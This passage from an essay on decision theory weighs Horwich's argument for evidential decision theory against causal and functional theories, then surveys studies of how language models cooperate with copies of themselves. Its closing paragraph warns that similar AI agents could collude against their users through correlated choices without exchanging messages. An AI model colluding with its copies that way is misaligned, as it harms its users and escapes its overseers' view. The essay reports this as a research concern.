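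This reply seems to defeat the charge as Horwich worded it. CDT favours what an act can influence, which in our world happens to lie in the future. Horwich could still ask why influence should matter more than evidence, but that is the original dispute between the two theories, not a separate objection about time.

Gallow answers by considering what someone who knows more would think of the choice. Suppose two boxes, Lefty and Righty, each contain $100 if a perfectly accurate predictor expected you to take Lefty, and $10 if it expected you to take Righty. According to EDT, taking Lefty is worth $90 more than taking Righty, so if you followed it you would pay up to $90 to take Lefty. A friend who could see inside the boxes would think you were wasting the money, since Righty holds the same amount and is free.

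An evidentialist can still give the familiar reply that someone who pays $80 for Lefty leaves with $20, while someone who takes Righty for free leaves with $10. The friend's advice leaves out the evidence that the choice gives to a person who cannot see inside, so the two sides are back to arguing about who ends up richer.

### Can a statistical pattern explain why we act for the future?

Price and Weslake doubt that a statistical asymmetry can explain the direction of causation. Such asymmetries appear only across large numbers of events, so they seem to give no direction to a single microscopic interaction. We could assign the interaction the direction that prevails around it, but this would be little better than Hume's view that causes come first by definition. It would also rule out microscopic backward causation by stipulation.

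Their second objection is to theories that trace the asymmetry of causation to the universe's very orderly beginning. If we learned that the universe must also end in some very special state, billions of years from now, we would still have good reason to plan tomorrow's dinner. Since a constraint on the distant future would not make it absurd to act for future ends, a constraint on the distant past cannot explain why it seems absurd to act for past ones.

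A choice can still have a point even when the near future is constrained. In their version of *Death in Damascus*, a traveller sits in Aleppo airport with a boarding pass for Damascus. He knows that he will meet Death at noon in one of the two cities, and that Death, who refuses to fly, is already travelling by road to the city where they will meet. The traveller can still decide whether to board. If anything, he gains a new power, because his decision now settles which way Death set out that morning.

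This objection does not apply to Horwich as stated, because he relies on an uncorrelated beginning rather than an orderly one. But a closely parallel objection is that the absence of correlations in the early universe does not obviously explain why someone should disregard what her act indicates about yesterday.

That is a problem for the book's account of causation, but it may help its account of choice. If Price and Weslake are right, the fork asymmetry doesn't justify ignoring evidence about the past, as a causalist might have hoped. Horwich, who called this bias arbitrary, never claimed that it did.

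In 1990, Frank Arntzenius raised a separate problem for Horwich's explanation of the forks. If the laws of nature are deterministic, two correlated events today have correlated origins in the first state of the universe, so that state cannot have been free of correlations. A defender could make the weaker claim that the first state contained very few correlations of the kind that later appear among observable events with no observable common cause. Fernandes expects a full explanation of causal direction to combine fork theories with statistical mechanics and an account of agency.

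### Evidence also points mostly forwards

Price and Weslake also complicate the charge of time bias by observing that even people who consider only evidence act mostly for future ends. If they did not, Newcomb problems would be everywhere.

Their explanation uses the example of a medallion that someone finds on a beach. If it is inscribed "CG 1753", it is evidence that a Captain Greybeard lies buried there. But if the finder engraves it herself, the inscription is not evidence about him. Deliberation gives an act an unusual history, which usually breaks the links that would have made the act evidence about earlier events but leaves its links with later events intact.

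This helps Horwich because EDT can explain why people normally act for the sake of the future without a special rule about causes, while allowing exceptions when an act is evidence about the past. Price and Weslake suggest that two-boxers have to explain two asymmetries, one in evidence and one in causation, while one-boxers may have to explain only the first. But the same point also makes CDT's bias look less arbitrary. A rule of ignoring the past would lead to the same choice as EDT in nearly every real decision, so people could have good practical reasons for adopting it.

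Some philosophers go further and explain causation itself through deliberation. Fernandes, in *Deliberative Approach to Causation*, proposes that taking an umbrella causes someone to stay dry if and only if her deciding to take it in order to stay dry is adequate grounds for believing that she will stay dry. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, similarly ties beliefs about causes to the conditional probabilities that EDT uses. He treats Newcomb problems as cases of strange causation. He recommends one-boxing in the most supernatural versions and the causalist's choice in more realistic ones.

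On Price's view, the two theories no longer conflict, so there is no time bias for Horwich to attack. Horwich's approach allows the conflict because it explains the direction of causation by a pattern of correlations in the world, independently of what agents need when they deliberate.

### Why people prefer their pains in the past

The bias that Horwich attributes to CDT is about evidence, whereas future bias is about when people would prefer their pleasures and pains to happen. Melissa Fusco has a fitting phrase for the bias about evidence in the title of her chapter *Epistemic Time Bias in Newcomb's Problem* (2018).

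According to *Belief in Robust Temporal Passage (Probably) Does Not Explain Future-Bias*, Horwich also defends something like the "practical irrelevance" hypothesis to explain future bias, on pages 194–196 of his book. On this hypothesis, people care less about past pleasures and pains because they can do nothing about them.

The evidence supports this only in part. When Latham, Miller, Norton and Tarsney (2020) asked people to imagine choices that could influence past events, their future bias weakened, but a significant amount remained. A rival explanation is that people believe time really passes, carrying future events towards them and past events away. *Belief in Robust Temporal Passage* tested this by asking participants to imagine being astronauts who had discovered that time does, or does not, pass in this way. Participants' actual beliefs about time did not predict their preferences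 as the explanation requires, though imagining that time passes made them more future-biased.

Horwich's explanation could help his case against CDT. If people stop caring about the past because they can rarely affect it, they may also have learned to ignore it when making decisions. This habit would usually lead to good decisions, but not in Newcomb's problem, where an act is unusually good evidence about the past. That would explain why two-boxing seems so obvious to many people, even if it is wrong.

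But causalists can use the same explanation against Horwich. If being unable to influence a past pain is a good reason to care less about it, they can say that being unable to influence the box's contents is a good reason to disregard what one's choice reveals about them. To resist this, Horwich would have to say that practical irrelevance causes future bias but does not justify it. *Bias Towards the Future* discusses the view that future-biased preferences are arbitrary, which would fit his position better.

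The comparison is limited in any case, because the agent in Newcomb's problem wants money to spend in the future and doesn't care for its own sake whether the box was full yesterday. Someone who cared equally about past and future pains could still take both boxes, and someone who cared only about the future could take one. This may be why Greene and colleagues found no clear link between such attitudes and the choice of boxes.

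## What does the argument contribute to theories of how artificial agents should decide?

Horwich's argument seems to have had little direct influence on work about how artificial agents should decide. Three of the main texts came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute: Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), and Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). None of their reference lists includes Horwich. The closest link is through Ahmed's 2014 defence of EDT, which cites Horwich and is cited in *Functional Decision Theory*.

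The connection therefore rests on shared arguments rather than documented influence. These authors also recommend one-boxing and deny that an agent should consider only what its act causes, but unlike Horwich, they reject EDT.

### Programs that meet their copies

Newcomb's problem is less fanciful for programs than for people. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), the statistician Radford Neal quotes Ahmed's view that no real person will ever face it. But someone who has a program's code could run a copy in the same artificial surroundings on a faster computer and find out what the original will choose before it chooses. Nobody can copy a person that exactly, and Neal argues that quantum physics rules out a perfect simulation of a person. A rougher prediction would also be enough. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent whose programmers know its workings well enough to predict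 its choices with 90% accuracy.

Suppose two identical programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma without communicating. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If they choose differently, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Let p be the probability that the other program cooperates.

| Theory | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Recommended choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | 3 | 1 | Cooperate |
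| CDT | 3p | 1 + 4p | Defect |
| FDT | 3 | 1 | Cooperate |

Under EDT, each program expects the other to match its choice, so both cooperate and get 3 each. Under CDT, defecting is better by 1 + p whatever p is, so both defect and get 1 each. Functional decision theory (FDT) is the view that one should choose as if settling the output of the decision procedure one shares with copies and predictors. A program that follows FDT compares a world in which the shared procedure outputs "cooperate" with one in which it outputs "defect", and cooperates because the first is better.

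The copies need not be perfect. If the two programs make the same choice with probability r, the expected payoff under EDT is 3r for cooperating and 5 − 4r for defecting, so EDT recommends cooperating when r exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. At 90%, the expected payoffs are 2.7 and 1.4. FDT gives the same figures if both programs run the same procedure and one of them occasionally makes an error. But if their choices are correlated for some reason unrelated to how they decide, FDT recommends defecting, as CDT does.

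### A choice as the output of a procedure

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, the other will almost certainly show the same, although neither affects the other. They argue that a good predictor similarly contains a model of the agent's decision procedure. When an agent considers what would happen if that procedure recommended one box, it should suppose that the model did too. FDT therefore agrees with EDT on the value of each option, but its reason is that the prediction depends on the procedure, not that the choice is evidence about the prediction.

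The difference matters when a gene causes both smoking and cancer. The gene does not model anyone's reasoning, so FDT recommends smoking. Yudkowsky, whose timeless decision theory was an earlier version of the same approach, supports the distinction by asking whether an agent would have reason to commit to a choice in advance, a test that causalists can accept. They already grant that an agent has reason to become a one-boxer before the prediction. The same agent would have no reason to commit to not smoking, since that would not change its genes.

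Horwich cannot separate the two cases this way, so he has to rely on the tickle defence. A causalist can reply to Yudkowsky that the difference disappears once the predictor has filled the box.

Yudkowsky comes closer to Horwich on time. He argues that the future is as fixed as the past, because it will turn out only one way. On this view, a decision determines the future without changing it, so the future can be both fixed and determined by the decision. He illustrates this with a version of the problem by Martin Gardner, in which a box holds a large number on a slip of paper. The agent wins $1 million if the number is prime, and the predictor chose a prime only if it expected one-boxing. Yudkowsky would still take one box, even though nobody can make a number prime by an act of will.

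Like the earlier Christmas gifts example, Gardner's version counts against Horwich's charge that CDT is biased about time. Whether a number is prime is not a fact about the past or the future, yet an agent following CDT ignores the evidence its choice gives about whether the number is prime.

### When both boxes are transparent

Horwich's position and FDT differ on what the agent should do if it can see into both boxes. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes this version, in which the predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full.

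If an agent sees the million before choosing, its choice is no longer evidence about the contents, so evidential decision theory values two-boxing at $1,001,000 and one-boxing at $1,000,000. Causal decision theory assigns the same values. According to Neal, advocates of both theories widely regard taking both boxes as rational here. Functional decision theory still recommends taking one box, because the predictor has already run or modelled the procedure the agent is now using.

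The case for FDT is easiest to see before the agent looks in the boxes. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent takes both boxes whenever the second is empty. If the agent would leave the $1,000 after seeing the million, it gets $990,010 on average. If it would take both, it gets $11,000 on average. But an agent that has already seen the million and leaves the $1,000 is $1,000 poorer than it could have been.

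Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this looks odd, but reply that an agent using FDT is no more deluded about control than one using CDT. A deterministic agent can perform only one act, yet CDT requires it to imagine performing others. FDT likewise requires it to imagine that its procedure has other outputs, even if that means imagining that a box is empty when it can see that the box is full.

Soares and Fallenstein give an example that is more damaging to EDT. An artificial agent owns shares in a company and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. She then demands $100 million only if there is a scandal or the agent will pay when asked, but not both. The agent knows how she decides.

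If the agent receives the demand and pays, there is no scandal, and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, there is a scandal, and it loses $150 million. Evidential decision theory (EDT) therefore recommends paying, although paying doesn't prevent a scandal. An agent that would pay receives the demand 99.6% of the time and loses an average of $100.2 million, while an agent that would refuse loses an average of $0.6 million.

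This is worse for Horwich than the smoking case, because the correlation remains even when the agent knows its own beliefs and desires. The riches argument also counts against EDT here.

### How evidentialists can answer

An evidentialist can say that EDT would recommend binding oneself in advance to refuse to pay, since that would be much better news than being the kind of agent that pays. The same reasoning favours binding oneself to take one transparent box. A designer who accepts EDT can therefore build a program that does well in both cases, but an agent that follows EDT and has not bound itself will still pay the researcher.

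A better reply is to question the foundations of FDT. To apply it, an agent has to know what would follow if its procedure had an output that it does not in fact have. For a deterministic procedure, this means asking what would be true if a mathematical fact were different. Soares and Fallenstein admit that there is no satisfactory account of how to do this. They show how one attempt, which relies on a search for proofs, fails with a program that always outputs "Low". The search can prove that the program never outputs "Medium". Since anything follows from a contradiction, it can then also prove that outputting "Medium" would bring the best possible result.

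Horwich's complexity objection to causal decision theory extends naturally to functional decision theory, and counts even more against it, because functional decision theory also requires agents to have beliefs about which parts of the world depend on the same procedure as their choice.

But EDT's conditional probabilities can also be a problem for a program that can predict its own actions. If the program is certain that it will not perform some act, the probabilities conditional on that act are undefined. Soares and Fallenstein add that a little uncertainty may not solve this. Suppose an agent would take the best option only if cosmic rays damaged its circuits. Taking that option would then be evidence of damage, so EDT might reject it. The simplicity that Horwich valued depends on agents being suitably uncertain about what they will do, which people usually are but programs may not be.

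### How causalists can answer

Causalists can agree that designers should build programs that cooperate with their copies, since CDT itself recommends this. A program that follows CDT and is about to be copied would rewrite itself to cooperate, because this would cause both copies to get a payoff of 3 instead of 1. If it had already been copied, it would have no reason to rewrite itself, because it could not influence the other copy.

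Soares and Fallenstein object that someone who obtained the program's code before it rewrote itself could still use that code to predict and exploit it, and that CDT would not recommend fixing this. Horwich's complaint about time applies naturally here, though the connection is a reconstruction. Two predictors could be equally accurate and offer the same choice, yet the rewritten program would treat them differently if one had obtained its code just before the rewrite and the other just after. Causalists can consistently answer that the rewriting influences only the later prediction, but a designer may still prefer a program without this weakness.

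Neal defends CDT differently, by asking how the predictor works. A realistic predictor could sort people into categories, such as philosophy graduates, and look up how often each group takes one box. Neal thinks people should then take both boxes, for the same reason they should smoke in the gene case.

He supports this with an "impersonal" version in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everyone. It fills every opaque box if most people in the population take one box, and none if most take two. Suppose you know that 80% of people make the same choice, but not which choice it is. If you consider yourself typical, your choice is 80% likely to be the majority's. EDT then values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000. Yet everyone in a given population finds the same amount in the opaque box, so the two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers. One-boxers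 do better on average only if we compare different populations.

The example weakens the riches argument, but an evidentialist can reply that you do not know which population you belong to and that your choice is evidence about it. Neal thinks you should ignore that evidence because you cannot choose your population.

He argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the person's thoughts. She then could not tell whether she was the real participant or the simulation. If she thinks the two equally likely and cares about the real person's winnings, one-boxing gains $1,000,000 if she is the simulation and loses $1,000 if she is the real participant. CDT therefore favours one-boxing by $499,500 on average. On this analysis, one-boxing against a very accurate predictor does not require EDT.

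Neal assumes that the simulation would be conscious, and he leaves open what an artificial agent should do. He suggests that the answer may depend on whether two identical runs of a program are one conscious being or two. But the calculation may not need consciousness. A program could be in much the same position if its inputs didn't show whether it was running in the predictor's test or the real situation.

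### Cooperating with agents one can never meet

Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher in decision theory and AI, applied evidential reasoning on a much larger scale in a 2017 paper on cooperation across the multiverse. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many agents who reason much as we do but want different things. Oesterheld argues that our choices are evidence about theirs, even if they are so far away that no signal could ever pass between us. If we give some weight to their values, they are more likely to give some weight to ours, and everyone can gain.

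Suppose two distant civilisations can each produce either 1 unit of what they value themselves or 3 units of what the other values. If both help, each gets 3 units, and if neither does, each gets 1. EDT recommends that a civilisation help if the probability of the other helping is higher by more than 1/3 given that it helps than given that it doesn't. CDT never recommends helping in order to receive help, because neither civilisation's help can cause the other's. FDT can also support the exchange, but only if both civilisations' choices depend on sufficiently similar reasoning.

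To act on the proposal, we would have to estimate what distant agents value and how closely their reasoning follows ours, without ever observing them. The proposal shows how far Horwich's principle could extend. If a strong correlation with something desirable is enough to justify an act, the desirable thing could be in the past or in another galaxy.

### What language models do

Many AI agents run on the same few language models, so they may already face choices like these. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and collected 10 answers at each level.

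Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected every time, even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, in 70% of its answers, but never cooperated at 100%. The older GPT-4o mixed the two choices at every level. When the researchers did not mention similarity, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time.

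The models' written reasoning suggests that most cooperated for their own benefit. At high similarity, up to 96% of the explanations said that similar reasoners will make the same choice, while few mentioned the players' combined welfare. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as beyond its control, as a causalist would.

These results do not show that the six models follow EDT, because FDT also recommends cooperating with a close copy. The models also handled evidence poorly. Kundu and colleagues told five of them that the similarity score came from coin tosses or die rolls, which are no evidence of how a player will choose. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised such scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%, although an agent that applied EDT correctly would have ignored the score.

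Another test, *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), had models play against copies of themselves. Some did better when they knew this, but only in games that reward players for making the same choice. In games where players need to choose differently, knowing could make them do worse, because both copies tended to follow the same rule of thumb. Larger models were not consistently better at using the knowledge.

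More capable models may nonetheless lean more towards Horwich's view. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Oesterheld and others, and Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. Both found that more capable models expressed attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory.

Developers might not welcome this even if EDT is correct. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents could also collude against their users. An agent that cooperates with its copies because their choices are correlated could do so without exchanging any messages.
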